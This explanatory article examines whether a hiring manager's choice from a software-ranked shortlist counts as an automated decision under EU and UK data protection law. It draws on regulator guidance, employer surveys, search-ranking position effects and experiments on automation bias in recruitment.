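# When a ranked shortlist counts as an automated decision although a person makes the final choice

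## What a ranked shortlist is and why the legal label matters

A ranked shortlist is the top part of a software-generated ranking of people, from which a person then chooses. Employers use such shortlists to decide whom to interview. European and British data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision about them counts as automated. Lawyers, regulators and employers disagree about whether a choice from a ranked shortlist counts as automated, since software has done most of the sorting but a person makes the final choice.

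An employer has one vacancy and 400 applicants. Software scores the applicants and ranks them by score. The hiring manager reviews the top 20 and picks 5 to interview. The other 395 get a rejection email. The manager turned down 15 of them, and nobody at the company looked at the remaining 380.

### From 400 applications to 5 interviews

Applicants supply the data by filling in a form, uploading a CV and perhaps sitting a test, and somebody at the employer or the software vendor has chosen what to ask for. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports in its *Key findings* that employers mostly use scoring and ranking tools early, before anyone speaks to an applicant, and mostly for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduate schemes where CVs have little on them. Many employers first ask a few yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant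 may legally work in the country, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this screening as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. Suppose all 400 applicants pass it.

Next the software gives each applicant a score, which is a number or grade that predicts or rates suitability or risk. In the process that the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes, the recruiter still influences the score by setting weights for qualities that suit the role, such as adaptability. The algorithm applies these weights to each applicant's answers. This kind of scoring is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), quotes the legal definition of profiling, which lists performance at work as its first example.

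The software then ranks the applicants by score, with no person involved. Unlike a score, a place in the ranking depends on everyone else who applied. A score of 71 might put someone 9th in a quiet month and 60th in a busy one. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so the applicant in 20th place may have scored 71.3 and the one in 21st 71.2.

That tenth of a point matters because of the cut-off, the rank below which the employer considers nobody. The vendor may have built the screen to show only 20 names. The company may have a rule that managers see the top 5%. Or the screen may list all 400 names, and the manager stops scrolling after 20 because they have already found five good candidates. The applicant in 21st place gets the same email in each case, though in the last one the manager could have reached them by scrolling further.

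The software displays the 20 applicants, highest-ranked first, perhaps with the score or a colour beside each name. The reviewer, who is the person who sees the output and formally makes the choice, becomes involved only at this stage. Here the reviewer is the manager, who reads the 20 profiles and picks 5. The system then sends the rejections. A person may press the button to send them, but one press covers both the 15 applicants the manager read about and passed over and the 380 the manager never saw.

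### What an applicant gains from the word "automated"

Suppose the applicant ranked 212th wants an explanation for their rejection and a chance to contest it. Their ability to get either depends on whether the law treats the rejection as a solely automated decision, one without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer considers the case and has the authority, competence and information to change the result before it takes effect. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, which hiring decisions usually do. The ICO's draft guidance on *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* lists shortlisting, recommending for interview and rejecting among the decisions that qualify.

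In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans solely automated decisions. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that an organisation may make them only where a contract strictly requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other articles give the person a right to know that automated decision-making is taking place and to receive meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences, both before and after the decision. The GDPR's preamble also mentions an explanation of the particular decision, but scholars have disputed its legal force.

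European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody objects. Its wording, which gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, suggests an opt-out, but the authorities reject that reading because an applicant who has never heard of the software could hardly opt out.

Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which dropped the general ban and kept restrictions only for decisions based partly or entirely on special category data (sensitive facts such as health or ethnic origin). Employers may automate other decisions as long as they provide the safeguards. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes these safeguards. Employers must tell applicants about automated decisions and explain how the tools work, and applicants who think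 a result is wrong can contest it and ask for a person to review it.

The right to contest matters in practice because even very accurate software rejects some suitable applicants. The ICO's draft recruitment guidance, written before the 2025 Act, gives the example of a graduate scheme with 20,000 applicants and software that is right 99.9% of the time, and estimates that the software will reject about 20 suitable people. The employer may accept that error rate provided that each of the 20 can find out what the software was for and challenge the result. An employer cannot avoid these duties by calling the process human if no person was meaningfully involved. But the ICO found that employers who believe they make no automated decisions often fail to tell applicants about the ones they do make, and the 20 then have no reason to suspect a mistake. Discrimination law and the general duties of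 data protection apply under either label, but people who do not know that software rejected them will struggle to invoke those too.

### Why employers say "decision support"

Employers have reasons to prefer to call their software decision support. If it only supports a decision, they face no ban in the EU and don't have to staff a special appeals route. They can also name a person who is responsible for the choice. Many employers sincerely believe that their software only supports decisions, and many vendors never designed or marketed their products to make them. However, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers, concludes that many are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The law allows an employer either to put real human review into the process or to automate fully and provide the safeguards. But real review takes up the time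 that employers buy the software to save, since reading 400 applications at three minutes each takes 20 hours.

Governments have used the same defence. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave some groups more scrutiny than others. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as Palmiotto recounts. The Home Office promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

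### How many employers rank or reject people by software

The most careful figures on employers' use of AI in recruiting are fairly low. AMOSA, a labour market observatory that works for a group of Swiss cantons, found in *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026) that 13% of the employers it surveyed used AI somewhere in recruiting and 3.6% used it to screen or preselect applicants. It surveyed 663 employers online in November and December 2025 and drew them from the contact lists of cantonal labour offices. All had at least ten staff and had hired recently. AMOSA does not claim the sample is representative.

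The staffing company Randstad and the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, surveyed 538 HR managers in Germany in the third quarter of 2025 and weighted the answers by industry and firm size. Randstad (2025) reports that 31% of the firms that use AI in recruiting let it make a preselection, and 33% have it analyse CVs or questionnaires. These are shares of AI users, whereas AMOSA's 3.6% for Switzerland is a share of all employers. Dividing that 3.6% by the 13% that use AI in recruiting gives 28%, close to the German result. In both countries, the most common use is writing job adverts. Among the German firms that use AI in recruiting, 47% of the large ones have it analyse CVs, against 23% of the small ones. Since large firms also handle more applications, the share of applicants screened by software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it for screening.

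The official British figure is much harder to use because it measures how firms label their systems. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, the ICO cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making for any purpose. A firm only answers yes if it believes that no person is meaningfully involved, and the ICO notes that many firms classify their systems as decision support. In a poll of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% reported that they automated rejections entirely, a figure that the ICO repeats in its recruitment report.

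American figures come mostly from commercial polls and are higher still. Ipsos and Google surveyed 500 US HR executives in June and July 2025, and half said they used AI to match, screen and rank applicants, according to Tech.co's *Study: Half of HR Execs Using AI to Hire Top Talent*. Resume Genius polled 1,000 US hiring managers for its 2026 report, and 35% said they used AI to screen or rank applicants, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Reports such as Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026) stated that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any review. That figure comes from a poll of 1,000 US HR employees, run through the online platform Pollfish in March 2026 and described in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). It is hard to reconcile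 with Resume Genius's 35%, because rejecting applicants by software involves screening them. Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume both sell help with writing CVs, so the Swiss and German surveys, despite their limits, deserve more weight, at least for their own countries.

### Did the manager decide?

On one view, the manager plainly makes the decision. Nobody gets an interview unless the manager picks them, and the manager could have ignored the order, asked for more names or thrown the list away. Employers were narrowing down applicants long before anyone scored a CV. They set a minimum degree class, or read until they had enough good applications and left the rest unopened. If an assistant puts the 20 best folders on top of the pile, the manager still makes the decision, and on this view the same is true when a program does the sorting. Another concern is that almost any office system sorts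 something, so a law that treats every sorted list as an automated decision would require notices and appeals for ordinary spreadsheets.

People who hold the opposing view start with the applicant ranked 212th, who got a score, a place in the ranking and an email. The manager may have been careful and independent, but only in reviewing 20 files. Given the cut-off, 380 of the 395 rejections (96%) would have been the same whoever the manager was. People who hold this view also reject the comparison with the assistant. An assistant who reads the folders can notice that a gap in a CV was due to a serious illness, while the software may simply mark the gap down. The manager was free to scroll further but didn't, so that freedom did not help the 380 applicants.

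Much of the dispute is about how many decisions were made. A person made the decision if the choice of five interviewees was the only one, but if there was a separate decision about each of the 400 applicants, a person was involved in only 20. The second count fits data protection law better because the law gives rights to individuals, and the ICO looks for human involvement in each decision about each candidate. The ICO also warns in its general guidance that an employer who misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person took part at the right point. Some would place the decision earlier still, at the scoring stage, a possibility that the EU's Court of Justice addressed in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring. Palmiotto thinks the division between automated and human decisions is itself mistaken, since most real systems automate parts of a decision and leave the rest to a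 person.

Counting also doesn't settle whether the decisions about the 20 were automated. The manager did read their files, but in the software's order.

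## What a single suggestion and a ranked list each leave to the person

Some software gives the reviewer a single suggestion to accept or reject. For example, a bank clerk opens a loan application and sees "decline", or a hiring manager sees one recommended name. A ranked shortlist of 20 names leaves the manager much more of the decision about the people on it, but less power over the other 380 applicants in the hiring example than single suggestions would.

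A manager who picks 5 people from a ranked list of 20 has 15,504 possible combinations, while a manager who gets a single suggestion can only accept or reject it. The list therefore leaves the manager a real choice, but the software has already decided who is on it and in what order. Every combination leaves out the same 380 of the original 400 people. Picking 5 from all 400 would allow about 83 billion combinations.

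Suppose the software instead put "invite" or "reject" next to each of the 400 names and let the manager change any of them. The manager could then open the file of the applicant ranked 212th, disagree with "reject" and invite them, which a shortlist that stops at 20 doesn't allow. A busy manager might well approve all 400 verdicts without checking them, because of automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information points the other way), but would still have the power to invite any applicant.

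*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) places single suggestions and shortlists on the same scale. In its model, an algorithm narrows n options down to k, and a person picks one of the k. The algorithm decides alone when k is 1, and the person decides alone when k equals n. A shortlist lies in between, though the number of names on the screen can overstate k. If a manager with one vacancy always takes the top name from a list of 20, the manager is accepting a single suggestion, and removing the other 19 names would not change any result. The same is true of a manager with five interview places who always takes the top five.

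One hire can't show whether a manager read all 20 files or simply accepted the top name, because somebody who reads every file may also find the first applicant best. A long run of vacancies is more informative. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) is a theoretical study of when a firm should take the top-ranked candidate and when it should pick somebody further down, given that it also has its own information about the candidates, such as whether they already have a job. A manager who knows useful things that the software doesn't should sometimes skip the top name too. If that never happens in 50 vacancies, either the manager's knowledge adds nothing to the ranking or the manager isn't using it.

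### One decision for each applicant

A manager can decide the outcome for some applicants and not for others. A manager with different priorities would invite different people from the top 20, so the manager's judgement matters to everyone in that group, but it has no effect on the results of the other 380, who are 95% of the applicants.

Once a ranked list has a cut-off, placing a candidate below it amounts to rejecting them. This answers the objection that the software doesn't reject anybody because it only produces an order. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes the technical version of that point, fairly describing the output of matching candidates to a job as an ordered shortlist and not a separate yes or no for each candidate.

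The decisions also depend on each other. With five places, inviting one person means not inviting another, so one could call them a single choice of a group. This describes the 15 people whom the manager read about and passed over, because they lost to others in the manager's own comparison, but not the applicant ranked 212th, who was never part of that comparison.

A manager may influence the scores by setting the weights, but that doesn't mean anyone has considered each applicant's case. Giving adaptability double weight does affect who reaches the top 20. If the scoring were a simple sum of facts that the manager could check, one might even say that the manager had decided all 400 cases by a general rule. But the manager sets the weights without knowing who has applied, and the software still has to turn each applicant's answers into a rating for adaptability. If it misreads what applicant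 212 wrote, the weights won't correct the mistake.

The same recruitment round can therefore contain human decisions about 20 people and automated decisions about 380, so an employer who describes the whole round as human is right only about the 20.

### Could the manager have scrolled down?

Where the cut-off is only the manager's habit of stopping at 20, the employer can reply that the manager was free to go on.

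Some recruiters go beyond the list they get. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a list of candidates recommended by an AI system, which they can use, add to with their own searches or skip. Across 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters on average viewed 106 CVs per job (median 84), clicked on 24 and contacted 23.

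Going beyond the list also seems to have affected whom recruiters considered. The balance between men and women was best when they looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves. But the recruiters chose which jobs to handle this way, so those jobs may have differed in other respects.

Jobindex is a favourable case for the objection because its recruiters have a search tool and typically contact about 20 people per job. A manager who needs five interviewees and has found five good ones has little reason to keep looking. Fabris, Rus and colleagues note that recruiters in earlier studies went deeper into ranked lists than ordinary web searchers did, but many hiring managers recruit only a few times a year. An employer that relies on its managers' freedom to scroll should be able to show how often they open files below rank 20.

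*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) modelled a CV search engine on the assumption that users view between 10% and 50% of the results on average. The ranking could count as fair to women and men more often when users viewed more of the results, and the order stopped mattering if they viewed everything. For 400 applicants, that range would be 40 to 200 files, while the manager in the example reads 20.

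Even if the manager reads all 400 applications, the applicants might not be treated equally. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) describes, again in theory, a human screener who has no bias against any group but scores candidates less consistently as they tire. A candidate's place in the list therefore affects both whether the screener reaches them and whether they get a fair reading.

### The chance of being seen and the chance of being picked

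Search researchers use a simple model of how people choose from a ranked list, often called the examination model. It splits the chance of being chosen at rank r into two parts:

**chance of being chosen at rank r = chance of being looked at at rank r × chance of approval if looked at**

In this example, three applicants are equally good, and any file the manager opens has a 30% chance of approval. The viewing chances in this table are invented for illustration.

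| Place in the list | Chance of being looked at | Chance of approval if looked at | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 0.95 | 0.30 | 28.5% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Bottom | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.5% |

The applicant at the top is 19 times as likely to be chosen as the one at the bottom, although the manager would think equally well of both. This is a position effect, meaning that a person's place in the list, not their merits, changes their chance of being chosen.

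The model also makes the scrolling objection easier to judge. If the manager cannot scroll past the cut-off, the viewing chance below it is zero, so the quality of the file makes no difference. If the manager can scroll but rarely does, the viewing chance is slightly above zero. With the numbers in the table, being able to scroll raises the chances of an applicant at the bottom by 1.5 percentage points.

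Small differences in score can produce large differences in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, ask whether it is fair for one group to get nearly all the exposure when it is only slightly more relevant. The same problem arises at the cut-off, where a tenth of a point separates the applicants in 20th and 21st place.

The simple form of the model assumes that rank affects only whether the manager opens an applicant's file. Once the file is open, a good applicant in 15th place should do as well as an equally good one in 1st. Experiments on web search cast doubt on this assumption.

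### Experiments with search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings from the first round looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first one far more. Their attention dropped after the fifth or sixth result, about where they had to start scrolling.

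Google may have put the better result first. The researchers tested this in a second round by secretly changing the order for some students. One group got the normal results, one got the top two swapped, and one got the whole page of about ten results in reverse. Separate judges assessed how relevant the results looked. In the normal and swapped groups together, the judges found the top two equally relevant in 79 cases. Students clicked only on the upper result in 20 of these, only on the lower one in 4, and on neither in most of the rest. Even when the judges preferred the lower result, students in the swapped group clicked only on the upper one 10 times and only on the lower one 7 times.

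Students looked at both results about equally often, so a difference in viewing can't explain much of this. Joachims and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust in Google's ranking. But the students didn't follow the order blindly. When the results were reversed, they looked at more of them, and the average rank of their clicks went from 2.66 to 4.03. They still tended to choose less relevant results than the other groups. The second round had usable eye-tracking data for only 16 students, five or six per group, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

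*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported that students strongly favoured higher links even when their descriptions were less relevant, and that looking harder did not make up for a bad order. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, using the same three orderings, so this is not independent confirmation. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), Guan and Cutrell placed the result that people needed at various points on the page. When it was low down, people spent longer searching and found it less often.

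In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski report more encouraging results from repeating the three-order experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received up to 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Overall, position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked.

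The sample was small. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information studies, so they may have been unusually good searchers. They also rated the results after choosing, which may have raised their ratings of the ones they picked.

A bigger difficulty in applying this reassuring result to hiring is that a manager who sees 20 plausible applicants can't tell from them that a better one is in 212th place. Someone searching for a zoo's website quickly notices when the top links are wrong and knows the right one on sight. The students also had only ten results to get through.

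### Experiments with job candidates

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how position in a list affects choices between people. They paid 1,079 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to act as employers. For each of three kinds of work, the participants saw ten candidates from TaskRabbit, a platform for hiring people for odd jobs, and picked four in order of preference. Some participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, some in random order and some in an order that moved the under-represented sex up the list. All ten candidates fitted on one screen.

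Rank still affected people's choices. Moving a candidate down by about three places roughly halved their odds of being the first pick, after allowing for reviews, reliability, experience, gender and the type of job. The same move cut their odds of being among the four picks by about a fifth. These figures follow from the rank coefficients in the regression, −0.716 for the first pick and −0.226 for all four, per standard deviation of rank, which is just under three places. For first picks, rank had more weight than the number of completed tasks or the share of positive reviews, but much less than reliability. The rank coefficients were smaller in a model that allowed the candidates' features to interact, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

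In the experiment, reordering the same ten candidates also changed whom people picked. For jobs helping people move house, women were 10.3% of first picks under TaskRabbit's order and 27.7% under the order that moved women up. Among all four picks, their share rose only from 23.3% to 28.5%. Order seems to matter most when there is only one place to fill, which is also when a shortlist most easily turns into a single suggestion.

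Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Participants had only a few facts about each candidate, and the researchers told them that the algorithm had analysed full CVs they couldn't see, which gave them a sensible reason to trust its order. But the researchers also deliberately removed the need to scroll, which a manager with a long list would face, and this may have reduced the effect.

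In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) studied how the task affects whom people choose. Online participants selected one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20, for ten different jobs. The researchers varied how much the candidates differed in quality and whether participants had to click to see a candidate's details. They also interviewed 12 professional recruiters and watched them work. They found that giving European and non-European candidates equal visibility in the ranking does not necessarily give them equal chances of making the shortlist.

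This makes it hard to calculate applicants' chances from their ranks alone. Fabris and colleagues measured visibility with a formula that depends only on position, much like the viewing chances in the table above. If position explained everything, equal visibility would have led to equal results, but the chance of approval also depends on how the employer sets up the task and on what the profile suggests about the candidate's origin. An employer therefore can't assume that a position effect from a published experiment applies to its own managers.

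An employer also can't easily measure the effect of ranking from its own records. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a study of a platform for one-off shifts, found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the recommendation in 16th place as a favourite than the one in 1st. The users weren't choosing job applicants. The platform also hadn't randomised the order, so the top recommendations may have suited them better. If an employer finds that its managers nearly always pick from the top five, they could be trusting the order too much, or the software could be ranking people well. To tell which, the employer would have to show some managers the same applicants in a different order.

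### When a shortlist beats either the person or the software alone

A shortlist can create position effects, but Donahue and colleagues show how it can also lead to a better choice than either the manager or the software would make alone.

Suppose A is the best of three candidates, B is second and C is third. The software ranks them C, A, B. The manager would have ranked them B, A, C. But the manager sees only the software's top two, C and A, so picks A. The software alone would have picked C, and the manager alone would have picked B.

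The manager can also make the result worse. If A is the best option, the software ranks the three A, C, B, and the manager ranks them B, C, A, then the manager sees only A and C and picks C. The software alone would have picked A. Donahue and colleagues prove that every case in which the person improves on the algorithm has exactly one matching case in which the person makes things worse. A shortlist therefore helps only if the cases in which the person improves the result are more likely than those in which the person worsens it.

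To work out how likely they are, the paper mainly uses the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings in which orders with more mistakes are less likely:

**P(order) = e^(−φd) / Z**

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ (phi) measures accuracy, with mistakes rarer at higher values. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, a person choosing from the algorithm's top two is more likely to find the best option than either the person or the algorithm alone.

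The gain can be small. The table shows the chance of picking the best of three candidates, calculated from the formula with φ = 1 for lower accuracy and φ = 1.3 for higher accuracy.

| Situation | Manager alone | Software alone | Manager picks from software's top two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal accuracy, independent mistakes | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Manager more accurate, independent mistakes | 74.2% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
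| Software more accurate, independent mistakes | 66.5% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Equal accuracy, manager treats software's order as the truth | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% |

When the manager and the software are equally accurate, the shortlist adds less than three percentage points to the chance of a good choice. A manager who is more accurate than the software gains almost nothing from it but loses nothing. When the software is more accurate, giving the manager the last word lowers the chance of a good choice. Donahue and colleagues explain that the person's accuracy matters more with a shortlist, because the software only has to include the best candidate, while the person still has to choose that candidate from the list.

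In the bottom row, the manager treats the software's order as correct but follows it imprecisely, adding random mistakes but no knowledge. The paper proves that under this extreme form of anchoring, the pair always does worse than the software alone. A manager who always took rank 1 would do better, at 66.5%, because that is the same as letting the software decide. In simulations with five options and partial anchoring, collaboration could still help if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

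Hiring often fails the independence condition. The manager usually reads the same CV that the software scored, so both may miss the same things. The manager also sees the software's ranking before forming a view. An interview would provide new information, but only shortlisted candidates get one.

There is also experimental evidence, from a very different task, that people choose better from a set picked by a machine. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to sort pictures into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier 84.8%. A system used the classifier's scores to offer people a set of possible labels for each picture. In one version they had to choose from the set, while in the other they could also answer "Other" and pick a different label. They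 did consistently better when they had to choose from the set.

That gives only limited support for stopping hiring managers from scrolling, because an employer with a fixed top 20 never finds out how the other 380 applicants would have done in the job. Each picture has a known correct label, so the designers can test how often their sets leave it out and adjust the length to match. The method for finding the best set size also assumes that anyone who finds the right answer in a longer set would have found it in a shorter one that still contained it. The researchers confirmed that people did better on average with shorter sets, except on very easy pictures, but no experiment can check the assumption for each individual choice.

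A system can improve decisions on average and still make some of them worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines cases that people would have got right alone but got wrong because the system had narrowed their options. Using data from two experiments, it reports a trade-off between overall accuracy and this kind of harm. In hiring, the harm falls on someone like applicant 212, if the manager would have invited them after reading all 400 files. Even if an employer has good evidence that limiting managers to 20 names leads to better hires, the limit still prevents the manager from inviting that applicant.

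## How often reviewers follow the machine

A hiring manager may be free to depart from the software's output but hardly ever do so. Reviewers vary widely in how often they follow the software. In an American experiment, people choosing between similar candidates followed a heavily biased AI about nine times in ten. Professionals in Italy and Germany who saw an AI's grades for two applicants picked the better-graded one only slightly more than half the time. Officials in Poland and Spain accepted a computer's classification of people in at least 95% of cases, though such a high rate can have innocent causes.

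### Two kinds of error

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a system's output, produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for example by inviting a high-scoring applicant whose CV shows that they lack a required licence. In an omission error, the reviewer misses something because the system didn't flag it. For example, a manager might not ring a referee because the software showed no warning about a false reference.

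The idea comes largely from aviation research in the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Because people also miss things without computers, *Automation*, a study from this line of work, compared people who faced exactly the same events with and without a computer aid. It found that omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. The aid also improved performance modestly whenever it made no mistake, so an employer could see both better decisions on average and new kinds of mistake.

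Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unflagged events (omission errors) and followed wrong instructions (commission errors) as often as people working alone. Training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because trained people can check an instruction they receive, but a missing alert doesn't prompt them to check anything.

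Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), attribute it mainly to attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling, and experts do this as much as beginners. This suggests that heavy workloads and deadlines would make the bias worse, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to check, and that time pressure seems to matter in some tasks but not in others.

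Reviewers may also follow the software because they feel less responsible for checking, as if a colleague had already done it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to counter this by making pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

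Overriding the software may also require a written reason, while accepting its output takes a click, and a reviewer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so no single figure for how often reviewers follow the software applies everywhere.

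### An experiment with biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased AI when they choose whom to interview. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, and got usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates.

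Two of the five candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications. To match them, the researchers had 40 other people rate a larger set of work histories and used the ones with the closest ratings. The fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications. If a participant picked him, the researchers took this as a sign of inattention and dropped the round.

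Participants did the task four times, once without advice and then three times with recommendations that the researchers had set in advance to imitate an AI. In one round the advice was neutral, recommending one White and one non-White candidate. In another it was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the remaining round the bias was moderate. For some participants it matched the preference for White candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models, and for others it favored non-White candidates instead.

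Picking three of the four qualified candidates means taking two from one group and one from the other. The table shows estimates, from the researchers' statistical model, of how often the White candidates got two of the three places. Half the jobs paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year and half paid $30,000 to $35,000.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
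| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

The title of the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) fairly describes the rounds with moderate bias, in which participants favoured White candidates about as often as the simulated AI did. When the bias was severe, participants still went against the advice in 9% to 15% of choices. White candidates for well-paid jobs would have been the majority of those chosen about half the time anyway, so the severe bias changed the outcome in roughly 40 of every 100 rounds.

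The experiment is good evidence that a human final choice may not filter out bias in the software. It is weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because the CVs gave participants almost no reason to disagree with the AI. Someone who can't choose between four similar candidates loses little by letting an AI break the tie. Participants might have objected to the racial pattern, but each saw only one severely biased round. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, which would have been a much harder test.

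The participants also had less at stake than a manager, since they earned a flat $8.65 and would never work with the people they chose. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) even when no recommendation favoured him, which suggests that some participants read quickly. The researchers removed those rounds, and another 429 because of an error in how often the advice favoured each candidate.

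Wilson and colleagues report that participants were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job if they first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. This figure covers all the rounds, including those without AI advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people follow the AI less. None of the separate comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

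Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. Among those who said the advice was unimportant to them, choices changed by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Perhaps people resist a bias they recognise. That would fit a German experiment, cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people relied less on hiring advice once they noticed it was biased.

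### Professionals who mostly ignored the grades

HR and banking staff behaved quite differently in an experiment that paid them for good choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done.

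In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided without AI. The rest saw an AI's grade for each characteristic, such as education or income, and an overall grade. Some of them used an AI that the researchers called "generic", which favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Others used a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had. HR staff earned money for each sum that a person they hired had solved correctly, and bankers earned what a borrower they chose had repaid.

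Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the people who decided alone, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The AI nevertheless changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many choices, in this case roughly 5,700 with the generic AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, accurately reports that people were just as likely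 to follow either AI, but this does not mean that they followed either one closely.

Differences in the candidates probably explain much of the contrast with the American experiment. Wilson and colleagues' four qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, so the advice could decide the choice. The applicants in Gaudeul's pairs differed visibly in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had already stated which of these they cared about. The reviewers' job experience and pay for results may also have mattered.

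Experience doesn't always make reviewers more alert, though. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers also describe an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI.

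### Newer experiments outside hiring

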